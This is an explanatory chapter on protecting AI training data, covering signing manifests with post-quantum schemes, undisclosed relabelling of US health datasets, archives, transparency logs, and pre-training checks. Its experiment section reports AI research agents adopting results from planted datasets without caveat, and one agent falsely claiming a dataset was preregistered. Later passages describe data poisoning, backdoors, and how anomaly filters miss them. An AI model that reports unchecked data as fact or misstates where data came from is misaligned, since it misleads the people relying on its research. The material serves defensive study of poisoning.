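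A signature on a PDF lets users detect changes to the public text in it, but developers usually extract the words before training, and the extracted text has no signature. Someone could then alter that text without the signature revealing the change. To keep the text traceable to the signed PDF, the developer has to check the signature before extraction, record the PDF's hash with the text, and keep the extraction program so that someone else can repeat the extraction.

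### Which signature to use

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends *quantum-resistant* signatures for training and fine-tuning data. The signatures in common use today, RSA and those based on elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have built one, but datasets can stay in use for decades, and someone who could break the city's signature method in 2040 could forge a manifest dated 2026.

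NIST's main quantum-resistant signature scheme is ML-DSA, which it standardised in 2024. Its security depends on certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. ML-DSA uses lattices with extra structure, which makes it faster and its keys smaller but gives attackers more to exploit.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some problems of this kind, found by one of its AI models. The attack needs a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices built from a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the number of steps is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

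ML-DSA, however, keeps *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising *k*, which makes the attack's exponent larger. The panel estimated that attacking even ML-DSA-44, the weakest version, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks on ML-DSA need far fewer operations but are also far from practical. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers.

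The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but it is still unclear whether the improvements will ever threaten the actual standards. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The sensible response for the city is to use ML-DSA at the highest security level its systems can support, as the panel advises, and to make sure it can replace ML-DSA quickly.

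That week, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. This separate warning matters more to publishers who already sign their data. The companies have not published details, but they say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. On December 2, NSA urged owners of national security systems and their suppliers to speed up the move to post-quantum methods.

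Cryptographers disagree about what the weaknesses are. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the curve behind the popular signature scheme Ed25519, are broken or much weaker than people thought. His main evidence is NSA's list of methods for operators to look for, which includes Ed25519's family and every elliptic curve except two larger ones. NSA still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384 for systems that cannot yet move to ML-DSA.

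The security consultancy Latacora thinks he is probably right, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) offers a similar reading of the advisory. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect them in the new advisory whether or not anyone had found an attack. That is a strong objection to reading much into the list. But he agrees that organisations need not settle the question before acting. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, likewise advised businesses to move quickly, though they found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

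For a publisher of data, adding a new signature is easier than getting users' software to reject the old key. As long as a developer's software still accepts the old Ed25519 key, anyone who can break Ed25519 can forge a manifest that passes, even if the city now signs everything with ML-DSA. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) therefore advises starting with the checking software that is hardest to update, and planning how it will be updated to trust the new keys and reject the old ones. This is harder with open data because the city does not know who has written a script to check its files, so it should announce a date after which nobody should accept the old key.

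The city can also sign the archived manifests of old releases again with ML-DSA while it can still vouch for them. If it waits until someone has broken the old signature method, it will have to compare each archived file with an independent record before signing.

Official deadlines allow more time than December's advice. NIST's timetable is set out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every key size after 2030, so organisations should be phasing them out by then. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2035 as the end of the second stage, with an earlier federal milestone of 2031 for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

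### Signatures made from hashes

NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which The Quantum Journal describes as a backup to ML-DSA. The security of SLH-DSA depends on a hash function rather than lattices, so the November results do not affect it.

The Lamport signature, an older and simpler scheme, makes a signature from hashes. The city picks 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of every number. To sign a manifest, the city computes its SHA-256 hash, which is 256 bits long. For each bit, it reveals the first number of the corresponding pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign a different manifest, a forger would need some of the numbers the city kept secret, and would have to reverse the hash function to get them.

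Such a key is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the numbers and let a forger combine the two sets to sign something else. SLH-DSA uses similar but more compact schemes and joins a vast number of keys in hash trees, so users need only one short verification key.

SLH-DSA has a particular attraction for datasets. The manifest already depends on a hash function, and if someone broke that function, no signature could save it. A signature built from the same function adds no new mathematical problem that might turn out to be easy. The disadvantages are size and slow signing:

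| Signature | What its security depends on | Size in bytes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | A 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 | Possibly weakened |
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | Factoring large numbers | 384 | Temporary fallback |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 2,420 | NIST remains confident |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 4,627 | The same, with a larger safety margin |
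| SLH-DSA, highest level, smaller signature | A hash function | 29,792 | Unaffected by the lattice results |

*Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) also gives the size for ML-DSA-44. None of these sizes matters for a city that signs one manifest a month. For a sensor network that signs a reading every second, SLH-DSA at the size shown would add about 2.6 gigabytes a day and ML-DSA-44 about 0.2 gigabytes. The network could instead collect a minute's readings in a hash tree and sign the root. This would divide either figure by 60, but would add a short delay and require a small proof for each reading.

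CIRG's panel encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations. The city could sign each manifest with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA, and tell users to accept it only if both signatures are valid. The two signatures would total about 34 kilobytes. A forger would then have to break both methods, whereas if users accepted either signature alone, breaking the weaker method would be enough.

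Bernstein (2026) argues for combining post-quantum signatures with elliptic-curve ones, partly because new software is likely to contain flaws. He wrote in June, before the warnings about existing cryptography. His point about software still holds, but if Valsorda is right, a combination that uses a 256-bit curve offers less protection than it seemed to.

NIST is considering more signature methods. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft of additional SLH-DSA versions for keys that make a limited number of signatures, which could suit a publisher that releases data monthly. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* names nine other methods still under evaluation. The panel wants NIST to prioritise standardising more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

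### Corrections and withdrawals

A signature stays valid after the publisher discovers a mistake. If the November file gives the wrong severity for 40 crashes, every copy will still pass every check. The city therefore has to publish the correction as a new version and tell people that the old one is wrong.

A useful *change note* lists each altered row with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason, such as a later death in hospital. If the file format is fixed, a developer can check that the note is complete by applying the listed changes to the old file and hashing the result. If the hash does not match the one in the new manifest, the city has changed something it did not list.

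Publishers issue a *withdrawal notice* for data that nobody should use any more. The notice should include the file's hash, the reason for the withdrawal and any replacement. The hash lets a developer search for the file in storage even if someone has renamed it. The publisher should sign the notice, because otherwise someone could discredit a sound dataset by posting a false one.

Publishers should usually keep withdrawn versions available to researchers who need to reproduce an old result or investigate a faulty model. But models can learn a false claim even from a document that labels it as false, so publishers should keep old files off the pages that web crawlers collect. Sometimes they have to delete a file, such as one that exposes private medical details or, like LAION-5B, links to illegal images. They can still keep its manifest and the withdrawal notice.

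Publishers of open data have trouble reaching users because the licence lets people download and share files anonymously. An email list reaches only those who join it. A small signed status file at a permanent address works better. It lists the hashes of the current version and all withdrawn ones, so training software can check it before each run and stop if the dataset matches a withdrawn version.

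The status file needs an expiry date. An attacker who cannot forge a status file might still block the new one and keep showing users an old one that lists no problems. If each file expires after seven days and users' software rejects expired files, this attack works for a week at most.

The holder of a private dataset knows who received it, so the holder's contracts can require recipients to name a contact, confirm each withdrawal within a set time, and report which models they trained on the withdrawn version. The recipients still have to decide whether to retrain those models.

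### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that its content is true. An official signature on ERA5 might have made people slower to suspect its falsely warm morning temperatures for Ethiopia.

The same limit applies to *content credentials*, signed information attached to an image or other media file about who made it, with what equipment, and how it was later edited. NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking provenance, but under the definition they quote, this information alone is not enough to determine whether the content is "true". Websites can also strip metadata, including credentials, from uploaded pictures, so a picture without them is not necessarily suspicious.

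Signing each stage separately helps investigators trace a false entry once someone has noticed that it is false. If the officer signs the crash report, the clerk signs any later edit, and the city signs the monthly file, an investigator who finds a false severity rating can see whether it was in the original report or came from an edit.

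## Undisclosed changes by the publisher itself

Access controls and signatures protect a dataset from everyone except its publisher. Suppose a new mayor tells the imaginary city's staff to delete the records of three crashes at junction 27. The staff can edit the table from their own accounts, sign the new file with the city's key and post it at the usual address, and the file will pass every check a developer runs. In early 2025, US federal agencies made a milder undisclosed change, altering the wording of more than a hundred published health datasets.

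### The relabelled health datasets

On March 5, 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) edited a table of veterans' health care use in 2021, which it had not modified since publishing it in 2022. The department renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same substitution in the table's title and description. Eight weeks later, the table's public change log was still empty. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a letter published in the medical journal *The Lancet* that July, describes this example.

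The two researchers searched the catalogues of the VA, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for datasets with a modification date between January 20 and March 25, 2025. They left out duplicates and files that the agencies refresh at least monthly. They looked for an older copy of each dataset, usually in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. This gave them 232 datasets. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to highlight every difference in wording and judged by hand which were substantial.

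| Finding | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Compared with an archived version | 232 |
| Substantially altered | 114 (49%) |
| "Gender" replaced with "sex" | 106 |
| Column headings or categories altered | 89 |
| Only descriptions or tags altered | 25 |
| Alteration recorded by the agency | 15 |

A few edits concerned other subjects. In four datasets, for example, "social determinants of health" became "non-medical factors".

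The 49% is a share of only those datasets that agencies had modified in those nine weeks and that somebody had archived. The CDC alone had 1,519 datasets online that January. The researchers compared only words, so it is unknown whether any numbers changed. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) points out that the researchers also could not look for similar edits under earlier presidents, because many archives go back only a few years. The study therefore cannot establish how unusual the edits were.

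### The likely reason

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, sent agencies instructions on January 29, and health agencies began taking pages down two days later. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) reports that the CDC had removed 203 datasets, or 13% of its total, by February 11. One of them, on heart disease deaths by county, disappeared on January 31 and returned on February 10 with "sex" in place of "gender".

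The agencies had not explained the edits when *The Lancet* published the study, but several of them discussed the order in a lawsuit that Doctors for America, a physicians' group, brought over the missing pages. The agencies said in the Office of Personnel Management's *Status Report* (2025), a joint court filing from May, that they had reviewed each disputed page and dataset and would modify or remove whatever the order required. The order is therefore probably the reason for the edits at HHS and the CDC. The VA was not part of the lawsuit, so the evidence about its motive is the timing and the identical wording.

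### What is established and what is disputed

Agencies changed the wording and usually did not record it. However, the VA table's modification date changed, so a careful user could see that someone had edited the table, but not what they had edited.

The harm is harder to judge. In 28 of the altered datasets, about a quarter, the new word made the description more consistent, because the same data already carried the label "sex" elsewhere. The researchers worry mainly that people may answer a question about gender differently from one about sex. If a survey asked about gender, the new heading misdescribes the answers.

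The old heading could also be wrong. *Beyond the Binary* criticises the federal register of health care providers, which had a "gender" field that allowed only "male" and "female" until April 2024 and never made clear which concept it recorded. To be sure what a column means, users have to find the original question.

In The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, Freilich, a law professor, said the edits also damage trust in federal data generally. This harm doesn't depend on whether the new labels are right. Michelle Kaufman, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who was not involved in the study, had already begun telling her students to consider data from outside the US government.

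People also disagree about what to call the edits. Freilich and Kesselheim call them "manipulation" and Kaufman calls them "doctoring", whereas HHS (2025) presented its response to the president's order as restoring "biological truth". "Undisclosed relabelling" is accurate and does not imply a motive. "Corruption" is a poor description of the edits as a whole. An agency normally has the authority to edit its own dataset, so its edits do not breach integrity in the usual sense, although a court later ruled that the instructions behind many of the changes were unlawful. The edits reduce veracity only where the new label is wrong. There is no evidence that anyone made them to influence AI, so they were not data poisoning.

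### What a relabelled column does to a model

Suppose a developer downloads a survey of 10,000 patients twice, a year apart. The publisher has changed one heading from "gender" to "sex" and nothing else. The two files have different hashes, so a program that deletes duplicate files keeps both. The developer's software then combines them by column name:

| Row | gender | sex |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, old file | F | (blank) |
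| Patient 1, new file | (blank) | F |

The result depends on how the software treats blanks. If it deletes every row with a blank, no rows are left. If it drops every column that is more than 40% blank, both columns disappear and the model can no longer distinguish women from men.

If the software keeps both the old and new files, each patient counts twice. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so the developer's margins will look about 29% narrower than they should. If the old file goes into training and the new one into testing, the developer will also be testing the model on patients it has already learned from, and the model's score will be too high.

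A different problem arises if the files come from different years. Suppose 10% of patients had an illness in the older survey and 15% in the newer one. A decision tree can learn to predict 10% when "sex" is blank and 15% when "gender" is blank. It will do well on test rows from the same two files, but its prediction for a new patient will depend on which field the clinic's software fills in.

The obvious repair, merging the two columns, is correct if both surveys asked the same question. If they didn't, most of the errors will fall on a small group. Zwickl and Cheung (2026), in *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research*, put trans people at about 0.9% of Australians over 16, or 900 in every 100,000. Suppose a model learns to use sex at birth to decide which patients should receive a prostate check, and a hospital then gives it records of gender under the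 same heading. If the two kinds of record differ for all 900 trans patients, the model will be wrong about every one of them and still be 99.1% accurate overall. Real records would be less uniform, but the overall score would still hide these errors, as it does with targeted poisoning.

The publisher could have prevented most of this with one sentence in the change log saying whether it had changed only the heading or also the survey question.

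### Independent archives

An outside archive can show what a publisher's datasets used to contain. The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School began copying the datasets listed on Data.gov in 2024 and released the collection in February 2025. The lab's *Data.gov Archive Search* now covers 311,604 datasets totaling 17.9 terabytes. Cushman, the lab's director, says its software attaches a cryptographic signature and a timestamp to each one. A developer can therefore check that a copy stored anywhere is the one Harvard saved, and compare it with the agency's current file.

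Harvard's signature proves only that Harvard vouches for its copy, so an agency could reply that the archive had saved a damaged file or altered it. A second archive that had collected the same file independently would make that reply much less believable. The publisher's own signature would be even better evidence. If the city signed a November file listing eight crashes at junction 27, it could still change the number later, but anyone who kept the file and its manifest could prove that the city had published the original.

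Incomplete coverage is the main weakness of archives. Freilich and Kesselheim had to exclude many datasets because they found no archived copy, and an archive that began in 2024 cannot reveal an edit from 2023. Archives in the publisher's country may also face pressure from the same government, which is a reason to keep copies abroad. *Preserving At-Risk US Federal Data at the University of Cambridge* (Cook, 2026) describes such work at a British university library.

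An archive also cannot replace data that a government stops collecting. *Trump escalates war on federal data* (Zapler, 2026) reports that, by September 2026, a tracker run by former federal data scientists listed 38 datasets that had ended since January 2025.

Private datasets rarely have outside archives. A company that sells data can revise last year's file and send only the new version to new customers. Buyers can protect themselves by keeping each delivery and its hash, and by signing a contract that requires the seller to announce every change to old records.

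### Public logs

A publisher that keeps its own change log can leave it empty, as the VA did, or rewrite it. A *transparency log* is an append-only log that an outside body runs and anyone can inspect. Web browsers such as Chrome and Safari already require website certificates to appear in such logs, so that nobody can issue a false one in secret. A log for datasets could hold the hash of every manifest a publisher releases.

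The log's operator joins the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root. Suppose the log has four entries and the root *R*₄. After four more entries, the new root is:

*R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄, *X*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *X* is the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. A user who saved *R*₄ asks the operator for *X*, calculates *H*(*R*₄, *X*) and checks that the result equals *R*₈. If the operator has since rewritten entry 2, the first half of the tree no longer produces *R*₄, and the check fails. The user needs only a few short hashes, even if the log has millions of entries.

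A dishonest operator could show one log to the public and another to a particular developer. Users can expose this by comparing the roots they received, or by asking several outside organisations to sign each root.

The log is useful only if developers refuse any file whose manifest is missing from it. If they do, the city could still delete its three crashes, but it would have to enter a second manifest for November, and everyone could see that there were two. They could see what had changed only if somebody had kept the first file.

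### Automatic comparison

Freilich and Kesselheim read the differences themselves, which would be impractical for 300,000 datasets. A program could compare each new file with the archived one every night, and could include the numbers that the study left out. It could list renamed columns, deleted rows and altered values, then remove everything that the publisher's change note explains, so that someone would have to review only the unexplained changes.

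Simple counts of datasets are an unreliable measure of removals. News reports have often said that 3,000 datasets have been removed since January 2025. *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (Ross and Dick, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) traces that figure to the counter on Data.gov, which can rise or fall simply because agencies reorganise their websites. Harvard's lab saw the catalogue grow by 6,000 entries in one month and shrink by 2,000 in the next. Ross and Dick's own tracker found only dozens of datasets that agencies had stopped collecting.

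Records of planned changes can help interpret an edit. The Office of Management and Budget has to approve even minor changes to the surveys and forms used to collect most US government data. It publishes requests for approval daily, and the monitoring project dataindex.us gathers them in a more readable form. If a heading changes from "gender" to "sex" but the agency has not requested a change to the question, it has probably changed only the label.

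### Legal duties and independent statisticians

US law requires some disclosure, but agencies have a lot of discretion. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires adequate notice when an agency substantially modifies a "significant" information product, and official guidance lets the agency decide which products are significant. As of their May 2025 filing, the health agencies had not classed any of the disputed pages as significant, but they promised notice for four of them as a courtesy. They also argued that courts cannot enforce their Information Quality Act guidelines.

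A specific duty to publish is harder to avoid. Congress had required the executive branch to disclose how it releases public money to agencies, but the Office of Management and Budget took down the database with this information. In July 2025, a federal court held that the office had to "stop violating the law!" (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

Official statistical agencies have stronger obligations. US law requires them to produce accurate and objective statistics, and many countries try to ensure that statisticians, not politicians, choose the methods and release dates. Only two of the health agencies in the lawsuit were official statistical agencies. One of them, the National Center for Health Statistics, reported that it changed none of the disputed pages to comply with the president's order. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the status protects data, since few of those pages may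 have belonged to the center.

These protections have since come under more strain. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, hours after it released disappointing employment figures that he called "rigged". In August 2026, the Commerce Department removed its scientific integrity policy's ban on political interference without announcing the change, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The policy covers both the Census Bureau and NOAA, whose weather data trains AI forecasting systems. NPR does not report that anyone has altered NOAA's data.

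In September, Zapler described a Reuters report that the health secretary had asked the CDC to remove a reference to two deaths from its online measles tally. By then, the CDC had agreed with Pennsylvania that measles was connected to both deaths. A White House spokesman told Zapler that the administration was committed to accurate data and that its work included making sure data "actually reflect reality."

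In a more serious case, Argentina's government replaced the official responsible for the consumer price index in 2007. For years afterwards, official inflation was far below independent estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over the quality of its figures. Under a later government, the statistics institute warned users to treat its data from 2007 to 2015 with caution. Economists noticed the problem by measuring prices themselves. Archives and logs would not have exposed it, because the figures were already doubtful when the institute first released them.

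### When the archive and the publisher disagree

In the US health case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025), dated July 2, required the agencies to restore pages and datasets as they stood at midnight on January 29, before OPM's instructions took effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, the judge found that OPM had exceeded its authority and that staff had two days or less to comply. By November 21, the agencies reported in their *Defendants Status Report* (2025) that they had complied for 192 pages and that another 27 fell outside the order.

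The remedy covered only pages and datasets that the plaintiffs had listed, and only changes that the agencies had made because of the unlawful instructions. It did not cover the VA's table. Dawson (2025), in *The Trump Administration Executive Order on Gender Continues to Reverberate*, notes that the court left the agencies free to try again with a lawful policy. At least one restored CDC page now carries a banner stating that the department rejects some of the page's content, so an AI system that retrieves the page receives both the text and the banner.

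The court ruled on how the agencies had made the changes, not on which label described the data correctly. An archived copy cannot resolve that question either, because it shows only what the publisher released and when. A developer who always preferred the archived copy would sometimes keep a known error, such as the one ECMWF corrected in its temperatures for 2000 to 2006.

If the publisher gives a reason that others can check, as ECMWF did, the developer should normally use the new version. If it gives no reason, the developer can train the model once on each version and compare the predictions. If the predictions hardly differ, the dispute doesn't matter for that model. Otherwise, someone has to check the original questionnaires or crash reports, and the publisher may be the only one who has them.

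## Checking a dataset before training on it

A developer has the last chance to find false records before a model learns them. For the imaginary city's collision table, a sensible order puts the quick checks with clear answers first:

1. Get the table from the city's own portal, not from a copy that turned up in a search.
2. Check the hash and signature, using a verification key from somewhere other than the portal.
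3. Read the change history, and see whether it explains every difference from the previous file.
4. Compare the table with related data from other bodies, such as hospital admissions.
5. Look for statistical anomalies, such as impossible values or a junction whose crashes suddenly stop.
6. Train a small model on the table and test it.
7. Record exactly which version went into the final model.

Checking the source and the signature rules out altered copies, and comparing the file with last month's version reveals edits the city has not disclosed. Neither check would expose a false crash report that the city published in good faith. Only outside comparisons, statistical checks and test models can do that, and their results are less certain.

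A dataset's change history can explain differences that would otherwise look like tampering. British police officers used to judge for themselves whether a road casualty's injuries were serious or slight. Many forces now have officers pick the injuries from a fixed list, which determines the severity automatically. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update* (2026) gave users about two weeks' notice that most past severity figures would change, to make them comparable with the new ones. The adjustment does not change the total number of collisions, casualties or deaths, so a developer can test whether it accounts for a difference between two files. If 30 casualties have moved from "slight" to "serious" and the total number of casualties is the same, the adjustment may well be the reason. It would not explain a fall in the total.

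Training a test model on a table this small takes little computation. The developer should train one model on the new file and one on the previous file, and compare their predictions junction by junction, because a single falsified junction barely affects average accuracy. The test records should come from a source other than these two files, such as crashes the developer has confirmed independently. Otherwise, a model that has learned a false pattern will score well for repeating it.

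This kind of test is much weaker for language models. Suppose a developer tests a billion documents by training a small model on a random 1% of them. If the billion include 250 poisoned documents, which Souly and colleagues found to be enough for a simple backdoor, the sample will contain only two or three, so the small model will probably be clean even if the full one is not. Testing the full model may also miss the backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider it inadequate to test only a model's answers, and note that examining its weights can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss.

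The final record should list the hash of every file, every change the developer made, the version of each filter used, and the rows it removed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every transformation so that investigators can work out which one introduced a false record. They would also record the address and download time of each web page, and the model that wrote any AI-generated text. If the city withdraws its November file, the developer can search these records for the file's hash and find every model trained on it.

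### Bought and in-house data

A company that buys data has no public original to compare it with. It can compare each delivery with the previous one, row by row, for the period both cover. It can also ask the seller for the original documents behind a random sample of rows, or buy a small overlapping sample from a competitor. Two sellers may have bought from the same collector, so the buyer should ask both where their data came from.

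For in-house data, getting the dataset from its source means using the original records rather than a colleague's spreadsheet. A hospital, for example, should have someone who did not compile the training set compare a sample of it with the patients' records. The people who compiled it may have altered the data themselves, or may hold an assumption that keeps them from noticing the change.

Insiders also know which checks they have to get past. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest keeping the details of data filters confidential and splitting the work on them between teams. They acknowledge that this makes the teams less productive and could make the filters worse. A small company may get more protection from asking an outsider to run one check that its own staff have not seen.

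### An experiment with altered datasets

AI agents now look for datasets themselves, and they often accept an altered copy instead of going to the original publisher. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, placed altered copies of real datasets where AI research agents could find them. They then asked the agents to research five topics, without mentioning any dataset.

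The topics were immigration and birth rates in Europe, discrimination in hiring, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. Some of the data began as official records. The genuine Philadelphia records, for example, ended in mid-2018, and the researchers added invented ones up to the end of 2024. For each topic, the researchers made two altered datasets, one that contradicted the genuine finding and one that exaggerated it. Each came with a description that argued for the false result. One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote the agents' instructions.

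They used four popular sites for sharing data and code: GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. To avoid misleading anyone else, they kept the altered datasets private and used software that made them look public to the agents.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent ran five times on every combination of topic, version and prompt, with three prompts, for 450 runs in all. In 49.56% of runs, the agent adopted the false result without any caveat. In another 9.78%, it included the false result with a caveat or some doubt about the data. Agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of those they blamed an error in method or reporting rather than a deliberate act.

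Gemini adopted the false result in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. The contradicting and exaggerating versions succeeded about equally often, so the agents were not simply accepting what they expected to find.

Asking the agents for a critical analysis reduced false conclusions from 61.33% of runs with the simplest prompt to 26.67% with the most critical one. This was because the agents were less likely to download the altered dataset and more likely to drop it as unsuitable for the question, not because they became better at recognising false data. Their detection rate stayed below 10%.

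Having the genuine dataset alongside the altered one did not reliably protect agents. Some criticised the genuine dataset because the false description described its methods as flawed. One agent falsely stated that the altered dataset came from a preregistered study.

### Two ways of making the agents more careful

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials, 150 with each of three sets of instructions. The first was the simplest prompt used earlier. The second also told the agent to behave like an honest and statistically rigorous scientist. The third added an audit of each dataset's provenance, with five checks.

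| Instructions | Used the altered data | Attack at least partly succeeded | Flagged the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Scientist | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Scientist and audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

With the scientist instruction, agents still adopted the false result without a caveat in 16.67% of runs. The audit cut this to zero, although agents still used the altered data in 40% of the audited runs. In those cases, they flagged the manipulation, added a caveat or kept the false result out of their reports. Zero in 150 runs is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

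The agents often disagreed about whether a dataset was suspicious, so the researchers also tried treating it as suspicious if any one of three agents flagged it. This raised detection from 30.67% to 72% with the scientist instruction, and from 77.33% to 96% with the audit. A developer who adopts this rule should also expect more false alarms. The audit already recommended against using a genuine dataset in three runs, each time because the data contained real anomalies.

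The agents in the experiment looked up data as they worked, and nobody trained a model on it, so the results do not measure how much an altered dataset would change a model's weights. The results do apply when a developer asks an agent to find training data, because that agent has to choose between the same copies.

The datasets were all tables, and the topics were all social questions, where agents may have weaker expectations than in medicine or physics. Another AI model graded the reports, though its grades agreed closely with a person's on a 10% sample.

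### Which signals worked, and how an attacker might respond

In the audit, agents were asked to compare the dataset with related ones, look for statistical anomalies, find credible papers that cited it, check its popularity, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. Gyevnár and colleagues calculated how strongly the score on each check predicted a final verdict of high risk. They used the *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of that verdict rose as the score on one check got worse.

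| Check | Odds ratio | How an attacker might respond | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with related datasets | 648 | Publish a second false dataset that agrees | Take comparison data only from known publishers |
| Statistical anomalies | 145 | Choose false values that look ordinary | Compare individual rows with the original |
| Papers that cite the dataset | 33 | Present the copy as the dataset in a real paper | Follow the paper's own link to its data |
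| Popularity | 30 | Inflate downloads or create fake accounts | Give popularity little weight |

These figures compare each agent's scores with its own verdict, so they indicate which checks the agents gave weight to, not how well each check would work alone. The explicit warning about manipulation was not the strongest predictor of the verdict, but it may have made the agents more suspicious in general. Rerunning the audit with a different check removed each time would give better evidence.

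Popularity is the easiest signal to fake, since three of the four sites count downloads by a dataset's own uploader. Detecting statistical anomalies also depends on the attacker being careless, since the audit caught signs such as impossible values. The researchers made the altered datasets the same way after adding the audit, so the 77.33% does not measure how well the audit works against an attacker who has read it and prepared for it.

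The invented Philadelphia records suggest a check that would be harder to defeat. If a copy includes records from years that the original publisher never released, the developer should ask who collected them. An attacker who invents plausible traffic stops cannot easily get the publisher to list them.

### Anomaly filters

An *anomaly filter* scores each record by how unusual it is and sets aside those above a cutoff. The simplest score is the record's distance from the average in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread. If hourly traffic counts have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, a cutoff of four would remove a false count of 500, which scores 30, but keep a false count of 95, which scores three. For text, a filter usually converts each document into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of other documents.

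NSA and its partner agencies recommend running anomaly filters on a dataset before training. These filters should catch crude damage, but they have done badly in recent tests against careful poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several anomaly filters and an AI judge on 5,040 clean math problems and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary problems with ordinary answers, and most configurations found none of them. The best configuration had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

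Other filters miss poisoned data because they check for different problems. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes tests on 2,000 poisoned conversations meant to make a chatbot steer its users towards a chosen target. Two sets of filtering rules rejected none of them. An AI model that screens for unsafe content rejected 0.4–0.6%, since a conversation can steer someone towards a product without containing anything unsafe.

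Quality filters for web text have a similar limitation. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages and then ran a standard filtering procedure. The filters kept only 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments, but they also kept only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so the removals had little to do with poisoning.

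Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the false claims. A good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning whether or not the sentence is true.

Attackers can also corrupt a filter that learns what is normal from the data it checks. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) pointed out that attackers could manipulate the traffic used to train a detector of unusual network traffic, so that it would miss later attacks. The city's developer can reduce this danger by fitting the filter to an old snapshot that other people have examined, but the filter will then need occasional updates as roads and traffic change.

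Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers test a filter by planting a few known bad records and counting how many it catches. This can reveal that the filter has stopped working or that someone has tampered with it. It is a poor test for kinds of poison the developer did not think to plant, and the developer has to remove the test records before training. Banerjee and Aarne also note that some poisoned data gets past filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is targeting.

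Defences can continue after training begins. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists methods that select the most reliable examples during training or reduce the influence of suspicious ones. These methods are less drastic than deleting examples, but they still need a way to identify which ones to distrust.

### Why an accurate filter still produces mostly false alarms

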